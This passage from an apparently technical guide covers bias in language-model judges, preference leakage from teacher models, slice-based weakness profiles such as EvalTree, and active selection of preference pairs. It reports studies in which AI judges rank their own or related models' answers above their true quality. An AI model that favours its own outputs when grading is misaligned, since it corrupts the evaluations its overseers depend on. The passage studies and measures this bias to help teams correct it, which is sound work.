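| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | +1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | +0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | +0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 |

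Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate, but it had little room to rank its own answers higher, since the other judges already placed them second on average. The pooled figure is also slightly inflated, because each of the other judges raised its own answer and lowered everyone else's. The shift is 1.07 places when measured against the average of all eight judges, where these biases roughly cancel.

Guessing explained much of the earlier work, but it can explain only part of this result. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer 4.5th on average. That would raise the answers of the two Qwen models, which every other judge placed near the bottom, so their small shifts may be partly noise. But random ranking could not raise GPT-5.6 Sol's answers from 4.7th to 1.7th. This is the best evidence so far that some current judges strongly favour their own answers.

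Nobody yet knows how often the favouritism is unjustified, because the physicians' review is incomplete. Answer Rank Bias uses the other judges' rankings as its standard, and Sol might occasionally be right to rank its own answer higher than they do. But the eight judges can't all be right that their own answers deserve a higher rank than the others gave them, since moving one answer up moves another down.

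GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition, apparently because it marked other models' answers even more strictly. Terra would therefore disadvantage its own answers if a team accepted any answer scoring above 4, but favour them if the team used it to choose between answers.

When Ansari and colleagues repeated the judging on 200 of the questions with each answer's author named, the pooled bias fell from 1.24 to 1.15 places. They also ran 200 simulated consultations, in which the models questioned a patient played by a Mistral model. The bias was about half as large in these, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer.

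### Why a judge might favour its own text

The leading explanation is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of a text, and its perplexity is a measure of how surprising it finds the whole:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per fragment).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely fragments. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it by picking fragments to which it gave high probability.

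Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested for self-preference in 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred its opponent's. People preferred GPT-4 in 88% of these pairs, so a judge that chose the stronger writer whenever it was unsure would show part of the same gap. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity responses more than people did, by about the same amount whether or not the judge had written them. If that holds generally, self-preference is a side effect of judges favouring text that is familiar to them. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, though, so they couldn't test this explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

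A second explanation is that the judge recognises its own style. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced some of the words in responses with synonyms. This lowered judges' preference for their own responses much more than it changed their verdicts on pairs by other models, and the paper attributes the drop mainly to reduced recognition. But familiarity could also explain the drop, since unexpected synonyms raise the perplexity of the judge's own text. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting both responses in a single "attractive" style cut Llama 3.1 8B's DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2, which fits either explanation.

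*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without any model-written prose. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200 fixed sentences, then scored one another's sets. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, five times the rate expected by chance. But self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's choices and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. This suggests that the bias depends more on wording and format than on what the judge would have chosen to say. However, a creative task in which the models wrote no text is very different from grading answers, and individual judges still varied a lot.

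Shared training data is the third possible cause, and it partly explains the other two, because models trained on the same text will assign high probability to similar text. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two different models on one dataset, both favoured their own responses less than before, presumably because their responses had become more alike. It is more worrying when a judge favours a different model because that model was trained on the judge's outputs.

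### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, gave this bias its name. Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards models trained on data from itself or a related model. They distinguish three ways in which the judge can be related to the model that generated the data:

- The two are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers built it by further training the other or by training on its outputs.
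- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and probably share much of their design and training data.

To measure the effect, the researchers had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The students started from versions of Mistral-7B or Qwen2.5-14B that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that they would not already have picked up another model's habits. The teachers then judged the students against one another on two public sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

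The preference leakage score compares the win rate a teacher gives its own student with the average of the win rates both teachers give that student. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second, averaged over the two teachers. If each teacher gave its own student 60% and the other's student 40%, the score would be 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students, the score was 23.6%. The same pair of teachers then served for tests of weaker relationships.

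| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge wrote the training data for a new student. The judge favoured this second-generation student almost as much as the first-generation one. The last figure in the table may understate the bias of judges from a different series. Those judges were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and weaker judges give noisier verdicts, which could pull the score towards zero.

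Every large score involved Gemini, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had scores between −0.1% and 1.7% with each other's students. Three teachers are too few to establish how common the problem is among current models, although Li and colleagues call it pervasive.

The leakage score also depended on how the student learned from the teacher. Training on the teacher's text gave the 23.6%, DPO on preference pairs labelled by the teacher gave 5.2%, and putting a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt as examples, with no training, gave −2.7%. The DPO case is closest to the running example, where the judge labels 8,000 pairs for training. In an evenly matched contest, a leakage score of 5% means that the two teachers' win rates differ by five points, which is more than the lead the team was trying to detect.

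Self-preference is fairly easy to suspect because the judge and the writer have the same name. Preference leakage is harder to suspect because the names differ and developers seldom disclose their training data. Leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. Teachers asked to identify their own students' responses were right 30% to 53% of the time, about as good as guessing or worse. The responses did contain traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was right 82% of the time.

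Most of the features that lead a judge to favour related models seem to be stylistic or related to formatting. When another model rewrote the responses to remove distinctive style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing distinctive formatting lowered it to 9.8%. The bias was smallest on mathematics and larger on writing and programming, so a team that tests its judge only on questions with definite answers may miss most of the bias.

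### Choosing the judge

The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a model family that produced neither the responses nor the training data. A different model from the same family is probably not different enough. In the medical study, judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each answer's own judge, so it can't by itself show that the sibling is biased. But if it is a plain average over the two judges, then together with the 1.22 figure it implies that a model ranked its own answers about 1.4 places higher, and its sibling's about 1.2 places higher, than judges from other families did.

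A panel of judges reduces self-preference but does not remove it. The average of all eight medical judges put GPT-5.6 Sol's answers ahead of Claude Sonnet 5's, at 4.30 to 4.39 (lower is better). Leaving out each model's votes on its own answers reverses the order, with Sonnet at about 4.5 and Sol at 4.7. Excluding those votes takes no extra work, and excluding votes from a sibling model would also be sensible. It is unclear whether a panel is more accurate than its best member. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels but have not yet tested one against physicians. The three-model panel behind the DBG score matched people on 74 of 100 pairs, with a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points.

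Hiding who wrote each response doesn't eliminate self-preference. Judges in the medical study favoured their own responses even when blind to authorship, and became slightly fairer when told who wrote each one. Chae and colleagues found that labels can matter a good deal, though. Judges gave the same sets of story elements an average of 4.9 out of 7 under the label "your own selection" and 4.5 under "another language model", whether or not the label was true. Perhaps a model doesn't reliably recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. Teams should still hide authorship, since doing so takes no real effort, but a blind test doesn't prove that a judge is impartial.

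A rubric alone also gives little protection. On a sample of 100 medical questions, judges with no criteria had a bias of 1.26 places, about the same as the 1.22 with five criteria. Yang and colleagues got a better result by making the judge choose a winner on each of five qualities separately and taking the majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models, but made the judgements longer and more expensive.

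The evidence is mixed on whether asking a judge to reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers, especially when the judge was a model trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues found little benefit after applying their control, and in Yang and colleagues' tests reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Reasoning is still worth using because it probably helps a judge find the right answer where there is one, but it does not reliably remove self-preference.

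Li and colleagues compared several remedies on human-labelled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often the judge wrongly chose the student's response than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points with no remedy, 15.6 with reasoning and 18.7 with paraphrased responses. Paraphrasing therefore did not bring the judge closer to the human labels, although rewriting the style reduced the disagreement between teachers. Only adjusting the judge's scores with held-out examples reduced the difference substantially, to 7.3 points.

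The team in the running example can check for the same bias with its own human labels by comparing how often the judge agrees with people when they prefer the successor and when they prefer the old model. With 150 labels of each kind and agreement near 80%, the difference has a margin of error of about nine points. The team could therefore detect a bias like GPT-4's in the Chatbot Arena data, but not one of five points.

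### Errors that different families share

Answer Rank Bias and the leakage score compare judges with one another, so neither can detect a bias that all the judges share. The near-zero leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that the two judges favoured the same features in both students' outputs.

Judges may share a bias towards longer answers. Across the medical judges, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for who wrote it. Some of the extra text may have been useful, and only the physicians can judge how much. Judges may also share a preference for familiar text. Wataoka and colleagues found this preference in judges built on different base models, and the same phrases may well be familiar to models trained on much the same public writing. Judges also fail together when none of them has the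 facts, as all three did in the last section when checking claims without the source. In Roytburg and colleagues' tests, judges voted for other models' losing responses almost as often as for their own, so one model's mistake can easily mislead another.

Shared errors limit how much a panel of judges can improve accuracy. If three judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10.4%. If half of each judge's errors instead fall on pairs that all three get wrong, and the rest are independent, the majority is wrong on 13%, and adding more judges with the same weakness cannot bring that below 10%. The effect on unanimous verdicts is larger. About 1.5% of them are wrong when errors are independent and 14% when half are shared, so a team that treated unanimity as proof would accept roughly nine times the proportion of wrong labels.

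A team can use the 300 items it has already labelled to test its judge to check whether two judges make the same errors. If each judge is wrong on 60 items and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 12 items. If both are wrong on 40, the second judge mostly repeats the first, and the money it costs would be better spent on human labelling. An annotator's mistake makes every good judge look wrong, so some of those 40 will be labelling errors, and all 40 should be the first items to get a second human label.

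## Turning evaluation results into a list of data to collect

Once the team knows how far to trust its judge, it can use the scores to decide what data to collect next. An overall score is little help, because it doesn't show where the failures are. If 78% of the successor's answers are acceptable, the other 22% may be spread evenly over everything users ask, or most may be about tax. In the first case the team might commission more data of every kind, but in the second it would do better to hire tax specialists.

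The team breaks the results into slices, as it did when it tested the judge. A weakness profile is a list of the slices where the model does badly, each described in words. For example, *EVALTREE* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes.

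Many benchmarks come with topic labels, but a label such as "geometry" may be too broad to help a team decide what data to collect. EvalTree, a method from Zeng and colleagues, automatically divides a benchmark into slices at several levels of detail.

### How EvalTree finds weak slices

EvalTree starts from a set of test items with reference answers. It arranges them in a tree in four stages:

1. **Annotation.** A language model reads each item with its answer and writes a phrase describing the skill it requires, leaving out the item's particulars.
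2. **Embedding.** A second model turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called K-means sorts the items into groups with similar numbers. EvalTree tries every number of groups from two to ten and keeps the division with the best silhouette score, which is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the others. It then divides each group in the same way, and continues until it can go no further.
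4. **Description.** Working upwards from the single items, the language model sums up the skills in each group in one phrase.

Each group, large or small, is a node of the tree. These stages don't use the model's mistakes, so a team can use the same tree for every model it tests.

To find the weak nodes, the team picks a threshold τ, the accuracy below which it would call a slice weak. For a node with n items, of which the model got k right, EvalTree runs a binomial test:

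p-value = P(X ≤ k), where X ~ Binomial(n, τ).

A node's p-value is the chance of k or fewer right answers if the model's true accuracy on such items were exactly τ. By default, a node counts as weak if its p-value is below 0.05.

EvalTree then works down from the top of the tree. It reports a weak node with at least five items only if all its direct subdivisions with at least 20 items are weak too. Otherwise it moves down and applies the same rule to the subdivisions. Suppose a model does badly on algebra overall, but well on basic arithmetic operations and badly on abstract algebra. EvalTree would skip "algebra" and report "abstract algebra", which is more useful to whoever writes the new data. It skips everything below a reported node, so no item appears under two weaknesses.

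Zeng and colleagues tested EvalTree on simulated results in which they had planted ten weaknesses. In one of these tests, on average 71% of the items that tested a reported weakness also tested a planted one, compared with 48% and 35% for two earlier methods. The remaining 29%, on average, of EvalTree's items did not test any of the planted weaknesses.

### The training experiment

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a weakness profile helps a team choose training data. They gave EvalTree the results of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small Meta model, on 4,000 MATH questions, and it reported nine weaknesses at a threshold of 40%. GPT-4o mini then wrote and answered 128 new questions, each aimed at a weakness picked at random. For comparison, it wrote another 128 from a single description of general mathematical reasoning. The researchers trained a copy of the Llama model on each set and tested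 both on 1,000 other MATH questions, repeating the training five times.

The targeted questions raised accuracy by 3.7 points, from 48.7% to 52.4%. This was 2.5 times the gain from the general questions, so the general questions must have added about 1.5 points. On DS-1000, a set of data science programming problems, targeted data raised a different model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%.

All the added data were synthetic, and no person wrote or labelled any of it, so the result does not measure the return on human labels. It shows that the profile identified useful topics, but a team would be wrong to expect 2.5 times the value from its annotators. The difference between the two strategies on MATH is only about 22 questions in 1,000, and the reported standard errors cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test questions.

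The result also depends on the tree. When the researchers built it with a different clustering algorithm, the gain on MATH was about the same, but the gain on DS-1000 fell from 7.7 points to 4.2.

### False alarms among many slices

Suppose the team requires 70% accuracy, and the successor gets 22 of the 40 items in one slice right, or 55%. The one-sided p-value is about 0.03, so the slice counts as weak. This would be reasonable evidence of a problem if the team had tested only this slice.

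But suppose the slice is one of 200 of the same size, and the successor's true accuracy is exactly 70% on all of them. With 40 items per slice and a 5% cut-off, a score of 22 or lower counts as weak, and each slice has a 3.2% chance of scoring that low. The expected number of false alarms is therefore about six. The team would almost certainly get at least one, and each would come with a plausible description of a skill the model seems to lack.

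In a more realistic case, the model has some real weaknesses, with a true accuracy of 50% on 20 slices and 70% on the other 180. The test would flag about 16 of the 20 weak slices and about six of the others, so roughly a quarter of the list would be false positives. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of tests, and suggest allowing for it when choosing the threshold.

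The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 slices, a slice would then count as weak only if the model answered 16 or fewer of its 40 questions correctly. That would remove nearly all the false alarms but would also miss about 17 of the 20 real weaknesses.

Retesting the 22 or so flagged slices works better. If the team draws 40 new items for each slice and applies the original cut-off again, it should keep about 12 of the real weaknesses and, most of the time, none of the false ones. This takes nearly 900 more items, which is manageable if a program can check the answers but too many if people have to grade them. In that case, the team could retest only the slices it would be willing to pay to fix.

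A slice that the team picks for its low score will also tend to score higher on the next test, even if nobody changes the model, because of regression to the mean. A score of 55% reflects both the model's ability and its luck on those 40 items, and choosing the lowest scores favours slices with bad luck. In the example where every slice has a true accuracy of 70%, the flagged slices would average about 53% on the first test and 70% on the second. A team that had bought data for them in between would wrongly credit the data with the 17-point gain.

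The effect is smaller for real slices but still large. If slices average 75%, and their true accuracies vary about as much as scores on 40 items vary by chance, the best guess for the true accuracy of a slice that scored 55% is about 65%, halfway between the two. The team should therefore expect the slice to score about 65% on new items even without any new training data. To measure what the data added, the team should compare the retrained model with the old one on new items, not with the old score.

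In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built trees from half of each of four benchmarks and checked the weak slices on the other half, for five recent models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A correlation of 1 between the halves would mean that the weak slices ranked in the same order on both. For EvalTree, the correlation ranged from −0.87 to 1.00, with a median of 0.35. In two of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the "weak" slices scored above the model's overall accuracy on the second half.

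Chen, Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which uses the models' scores to decide how to divide the items and had correlations of at least 0.70. They also ran EvalTree themselves, and some of the correlations were probably calculated from only a few slices. Still, EvalTree's rankings were too unstable for a team to order data based on the first test alone.

Their own headline contrasts need the same care. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart overall but 16.7 points apart on reasoning about markets, where Claude scored 100% and GPT-5.4 83.3%. Those percentages would fit a slice of 18 questions. If that was its size, the gap is three questions. The gap was also picked out from many slices because it was large.

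Results from small slices are the least reliable. Five items are enough for EvalTree to report a node, and at a threshold of 70%, one right answer out of five has about the same p-value as 22 out of 40. The p-value doesn't measure how bad the weakness is, so a team should also look at the number of items.

### Finding out what went wrong

Retesting guards against chance results but not against a faulty judge. Suppose 90% of the successor's answers about tax are acceptable, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of the good ones, perhaps because it applies last year's rules. If it catches 80% of the bad ones, as the judge tested earlier did, it will pass only 65% of the answers. The slice will look weak on every retest with the same judge. Collecting new training data will not help, and may teach the model last year's rules.

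Before the team commissions any data, a person should therefore read some of the failures in each slice and decide whether the model, the question or the judge was at fault. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), a judge scored a model's output on 1,500 claims involving repairs, and the researchers inspected the 81 that scored below 0.8. A substantial fraction were acceptable answers that differed from the reference only in wording or level of detail. The real errors were of several kinds, with no dominant weakness to target with new data.

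Human judgements can mislead in the same way. When Zeng and colleagues ran EvalTree on votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked well below much weaker models on a node about inclusive and ethical communication. Many of the requests at this node were toxic, and GPT-4 tended to refuse them. When one response was toxic and the other was not, voters chose the toxic one 87% of the time at this node, compared with 51% across the dataset. A team that used this ranking to decide what data to collect would have paid for data that taught its model to comply with toxic requests.

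Twenty failures per slice is probably enough to catch a fault that accounts for most of them. The reader should see some passes as well, because a judge that is too lenient hides weaknesses instead of inventing them. (Some failures never appear in any slice because the judge cannot see them at all, which matters most when the judge also shapes the training data.)

Reading the failures also helps to identify the missing skill, which may not be the topic of the question. In *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini read small models' wrong answers to MATH questions and name the missing skills. Even models with extensive training on MATH often failed on basic algebra. A team that saw such a model fail at advanced problems might order more of them, when the model needed practice in rearranging equations.

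### Ranking the confirmed weaknesses

The slice with the lowest score is not necessarily the one to fix first. A team should consider how often users make that kind of request, how much harm a failure does, how far new data is likely to reduce the failures, and what the data costs. One simple way to combine these is

benefit per $1,000 = requests × severity × expected fall in failure rate / cost in thousands of dollars.

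Suppose the team has confirmed four weaknesses and made the following estimates.

| Weakness | Accuracy | Requests per 10,000 | Severity | Expected fall in failure rate | Cost of data | Benefit per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | 55% | 400 | 2 | 10 points | $2,000 | 40 |
| Drug doses | 62% | 50 | 20 | 10 points | $5,000 | 20 |
| Current prices | 50% | 600 | 3 | 1 point | $1,500 | 12 |
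| Poems in strict metre | 35% | 30 | 1 | 20 points | $1,500 | 4 |

The poems have the lowest accuracy but come last, because few users ask for them and a bad one does little harm. The order of the first two depends heavily on the severity weights, which are a matter of judgement. If the team judged a wrong dose to be 20 times as bad as a wrong formula, rather than 10 times, the two would tie. It is best to set these weights before seeing the list, so that nobody adjusts them to favour a project they already like.

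The frequencies should come from real use. A benchmark may devote a tenth of its questions to a subject that users almost never raise.

The expected fall in the failure rate is the hardest number to estimate. For some weaknesses it is close to zero however much the team spends. For example, prices change daily, so a model needs to look them up. Alibaba's technical report *IndustryLLM* (2026), on a model that helps buyers find industrial parts, makes the same point about product certificates. Training can teach the model what a certificate means, but not whether a particular pump has one.

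Where training could help, the team can check how well the training pool already covers the skill. If the pool holds thousands of good examples and the model still fails, a few hundred more are unlikely to change much. In *AutoSFT*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) built this check into a system of AI agents that revises training data. One of the agents writes new examples only for skills that the pool barely covers.

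A small trial is better evidence. The Allen Institute for AI tested candidate datasets for its Olmo 3 models in short training runs called microanneals. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports gains of 8.0 and 18.5 points on MATH from maths data in these runs. A team could run a similar trial with the first 100 or 200 labels for a slice before ordering the rest.

The data order should describe more than a topic. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) matches a weak slice to training documents that cover its subject, have a similar format, and require the operation the model gets wrong. For the spreadsheet slice, these might be real requests that refer to several sheets at once, since general articles about spreadsheets would cover the subject but not the difficulty. Choosing which responses to those requests people should label is a separate decision.

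### Keeping the test usable

Showing annotators the items the model failed and asking for more like these is likely to spoil the test. Suppose the new data contains near-copies of 10 of the 18 items that the successor got wrong in the 40-item slice. If it memorises those answers, its score rises from 22 to 32, or 80%, although it may be no better at anything else. The successor then passes the slice, and the team stops collecting data for a weakness it may still have.

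Developers usually try to keep test questions out of the training data by removing text that shares runs of words with the test. Alibaba did this for IndustryBench, its own set of 2,049 questions about industrial products, and for 13 other benchmarks. But the report acknowledges that such filters miss paraphrases, and that errors on IndustryBench guided the choice of data throughout. It therefore calls IndustryBench a "developmental diagnostic" and not a blind test. Any benchmark that has directed data collection should be treated the same way, even if none of its items has leaked.

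A safer brief describes the skill without showing the items. *ZenGen* (2026), a report on training models in social reasoning, uses a version of this. The developers sample failures that involve the same skill, have a model summarise them in a diagnosis, and have other models write new examples from that diagnosis. This makes near-copies of the items less likely, though a detailed diagnosis can still reveal a lot about them.

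Reusing a test also inflates the best score, because picking the highest of many scores favours lucky ones. In one comparison, the AutoSFT agents revised the training data 30 times and scored every version on the same benchmark, IFEval. The best version scored 67.1, against 60.6 for the best of 30 versions from a single agent. If 30 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about one point, the highest would be about two points too high. Both results were the best of 30, so the 6.5-point difference may be roughly right, but neither score is a fair estimate of how good the model is.

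The remedy is to keep separate sets of items for finding weaknesses, confirming them, and measuring the final model. Developers should not use a slice-by-slice breakdown of the last set to plan the next round, because that would make it another diagnostic set. *MedQ-Engine* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to assess the quality of medical images, went further and took its training pool, diagnostic set and test set from different patients and scanning sessions. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be to draw the final set from requests that arrive after data collection has finished.

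### Targeted and broad collection compared

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many ways of using evaluations to choose data, but most of that data is synthetic or already exists. This is understandable, since a team can generate 25,000 synthetic examples overnight, but it means the reports contain little about human labelling. Few of the reports test whether choosing data this way helped, but four comparisons from developers and academic researchers do.

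| Source | Measure | Targeted | Broad | Data on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Accuracy on MATH | 52.4% | About 50.2% | 128 synthetic questions |
| He, Panigrahi and colleagues | Accuracy on MATH | 51.5% | 45.2% | 9,500 examples from an existing set |
| *IndustryLLM* | Judge's score, 0 to 5 | 2.217 | 2.206 | 25,000 synthetic questions |
| Liu, Ning and colleagues | Accuracy on image questions | 78.2% | 68.7% | 10,000 labelled images |

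Targeting gave better results in every comparison, but by very different amounts. The Alibaba comparison is the cleanest because both sets of questions came from the same process. The team had a small model answer each question eight times, and a judge scored the answers. One set contained only questions with low average scores, while the other was a random sample. On 5,000 new questions, the model trained on the targeted set assigned the reference answer a higher probability than the other model did 51.6% of the time. Training on documents alone gave a judge's score of 2.159, and about four fifths of the improvement over that score came from adding questions of any kind.

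The medical image study had the largest difference and comes closest to testing human labelling. Medical experts reviewed all of the first 2,000 labels, which GPT-4o had drafted, and about 18% of the later ones. The researchers report that 10,000 targeted images did better than 40,000 random ones, but the random version also lacked other parts of their system, such as expert review and quality filters. When they removed only the priority given to weak skills, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.9%, so targeting alone accounts for about three points of the nine-point difference.

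The results from He, Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that targeting helps most when a model has already learned most of what its training set can teach it. Their Llama model had reached that point with the MATH training set, and training on the whole set again, with extra solutions, raised its accuracy by only about one point. Choosing examples by missing skill raised it by 7.5 points. Choosing examples that resembled the failed questions raised it by two, so identifying the missing skill seems to have mattered more than finding similar questions. With a second model, Qwen2.5-3B, choosing by missing skill beat broad training by only 1.8 points. Alibaba's model was small and new to its field, so perhaps it had enough left to learn that almost any question was useful.

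It therefore seems reasonable to spend part of the labelling budget on confirmed weaknesses and keep the rest broad when a model has already had a lot of general training, like the successor in the running example. Broad data also protects what the model already does well, which is why Alibaba kept about 60% of its main training mix general. The team could test the split by training one copy of the model on targeted labels and another on the same number of random ones. But with 500 human grades for each copy, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about six points, too wide to detect the three-point gain from targeting in the medical study.

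## Choosing which response pairs people should compare

Once the team has its prompts, it has to decide which responses people should compare. In the running example each prompt has two responses, so the only choice is which of the 10,000 pairs to label. A team that generates more responses per prompt has far more pairs to choose from, since 30 responses to one prompt make 435 pairs.

Active learning means using a model to choose which items to label, retraining it on the new labels, and repeating. The simplest version asks people to compare the pairs where the reward model is least sure of the winner. But a reward model can be unsure for two reasons, and more labels help with only one of them.

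### Uncertainty that labels can and cannot reduce

Suppose a reward model puts the chance of winning at 50% in two pairs. The first is a pair of jokes that would split people evenly no matter how many were asked. The second is a pair of answers about Portuguese inheritance law, one of which is wrong, and the model was trained on too few legal answers to identify the wrong one. The uncertainty about the law is reducible, or epistemic, because labels on legal answers would train the model to tell the two apart. The uncertainty about the jokes is irreducible, or aleatoric, so once the first few labels have shown that people disagree, more labels add almost nothing.

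A single reward model outputs 50% for both pairs, so its prediction can't distinguish them. An ensemble roughly can. This is a group of models trained on the same labels from different random starting settings, and their predictions tend to be similar where the labels settle the answer and to differ where they don't. Suppose four reward models differ on which legal answer is better, predicting that the first leads the second by 1.6, 1.6, −1.4 and −1.4 points. The average lead is 0.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5. For the jokes, all four predict a close result, with leads of 0.3, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1. The average is again 0.1, but the standard deviation is only 0.2.

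Running many full-size reward models would be expensive. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, used a cheaper design. One language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and 20 small networks, called heads, each convert that list into a reward. Only the heads learn from new labels. If r is the average of their rewards and s is the standard deviation, then

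upper bound = r + βs and lower bound = r − βs,

where β is 1 or 2. Two penalties during training keep the bounds meaningful. Because only the differences between rewards affect the predictions, one head could drift far above the rest, and the ensemble would look uncertain for no reason. The first penalty prevents this by keeping rewards centred near zero. The second holds each head close to its random starting point, so that the heads don't all converge on one answer too early.

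The bounds measure only how much the heads disagree. All 20 take the same list of numbers as input, and if that list doesn't capture the difference between a sound legal argument and a merely plausible one, the heads may all agree on the wrong answer.

### Four acquisition rules

Predictive entropy measures how varied a language model's responses to a prompt are. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, estimated it by sampling N = 8 responses to each prompt and averaging their log-probabilities:

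H(x) ≈ −(1/N) Σ log p(yₙ | x).

The rule picks the prompts with the highest entropy. It needs no reward model, but entropy only loosely indicates how much the model would learn from a label. A request for a poem has high entropy because many poems are possible, whether or not the model can tell a good one from a bad one. Prompts that call for long answers also tend to have high entropy, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

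The widest-interval rule uses the ensemble's bounds. For responses A and B, the highest plausible gap is A's upper bound minus B's lower bound, and the lowest plausible gap is A's lower bound minus B's upper bound. The rule, which Melikidze and colleagues test under the name InfoMax, picks the pair that maximises

σ(highest gap) − σ(lowest gap).

This is the distance between the highest and lowest plausible chances that A wins.

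Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, arrives at a similar measure without an ensemble. In their statistical survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues explain that if a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, then training a reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. Statisticians have long had methods for choosing the data points for a regression. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, apply one of them and pick the pair with the highest value of

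√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z = φ(A) − φ(B) and H = Σ p(1 − p)zzᵀ + λI.

Here φ(A) is the list of A's features, the sum runs over the pairs that already have labels, and p is the predicted chance that the first response in each pair wins. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that keeps H invertible. H measures how much information the labels provide in each direction. Suppose that responses differ only in length and politeness, that λ is 1, and that the team has labelled 100 close pairs, each differing by one unit of length. Each label adds 0.25 to the entry for length, so another such pair scores 1/√26, or about 0.2. A pair that differs by one unit of politeness scores 1, so the rule picks that pair.

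Real reward models have far more than two features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so 2,000 labels would leave at least 2,096 directions with no data. The rule's estimate of uncertainty in those directions depends entirely on λ.

The last rule selects the pair with the largest plausible quality gap. Melikidze and colleagues' version, DeltaUCB (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"), picks the pair with the highest σ(highest gap).

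### A worked example

Suppose the ensemble makes these predictions for three pairs.

| Pair | Predicted lead of A over B | Plausible leads | Chance that A wins | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 ± 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 47.5% to 57.4% | 9.9 points |
| Second | 0.1 ± 1.5 | −1.4 to 1.6 | 19.8% to 83.2% | 63.4 points |
| Third | 3.0 ± 0.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 92.4% to 97.1% | 4.7 points |

A rule that picked the pair closest to 50% would rank the first two pairs equally, because A's predicted chance of winning is 52.5% in both. The widest-interval rule picks the second pair. DeltaUCB picks the third, where A's chance of winning could be as high as 97.1%.

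The two rules differ because a label can serve two purposes. One is to give the reward model new information. A label on the second pair could change the model's predictions a good deal, while a label on the third will almost certainly favour A, as the model already predicts. The other is to provide a training example for the language model. In DPO, an excellent answer paired with a poor one is a clearer example of what to change than two middling answers would be. The label is also more reliable when the gap in quality is larger. If A's true lead is 3 points, about 95% of labels will favour it, but if the lead is 0.1, nearly half will favour the slightly worse response.

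DeltaUCB tends to choose the pairs that least need a human label, which is a drawback for a team trying to save human effort. If the ensemble's predictions are accurate, an annotator would disagree with it on the third pair about one time in 20. A team might let a model label pairs like that and keep its annotators for the others, provided the team checks some of the model's labels.

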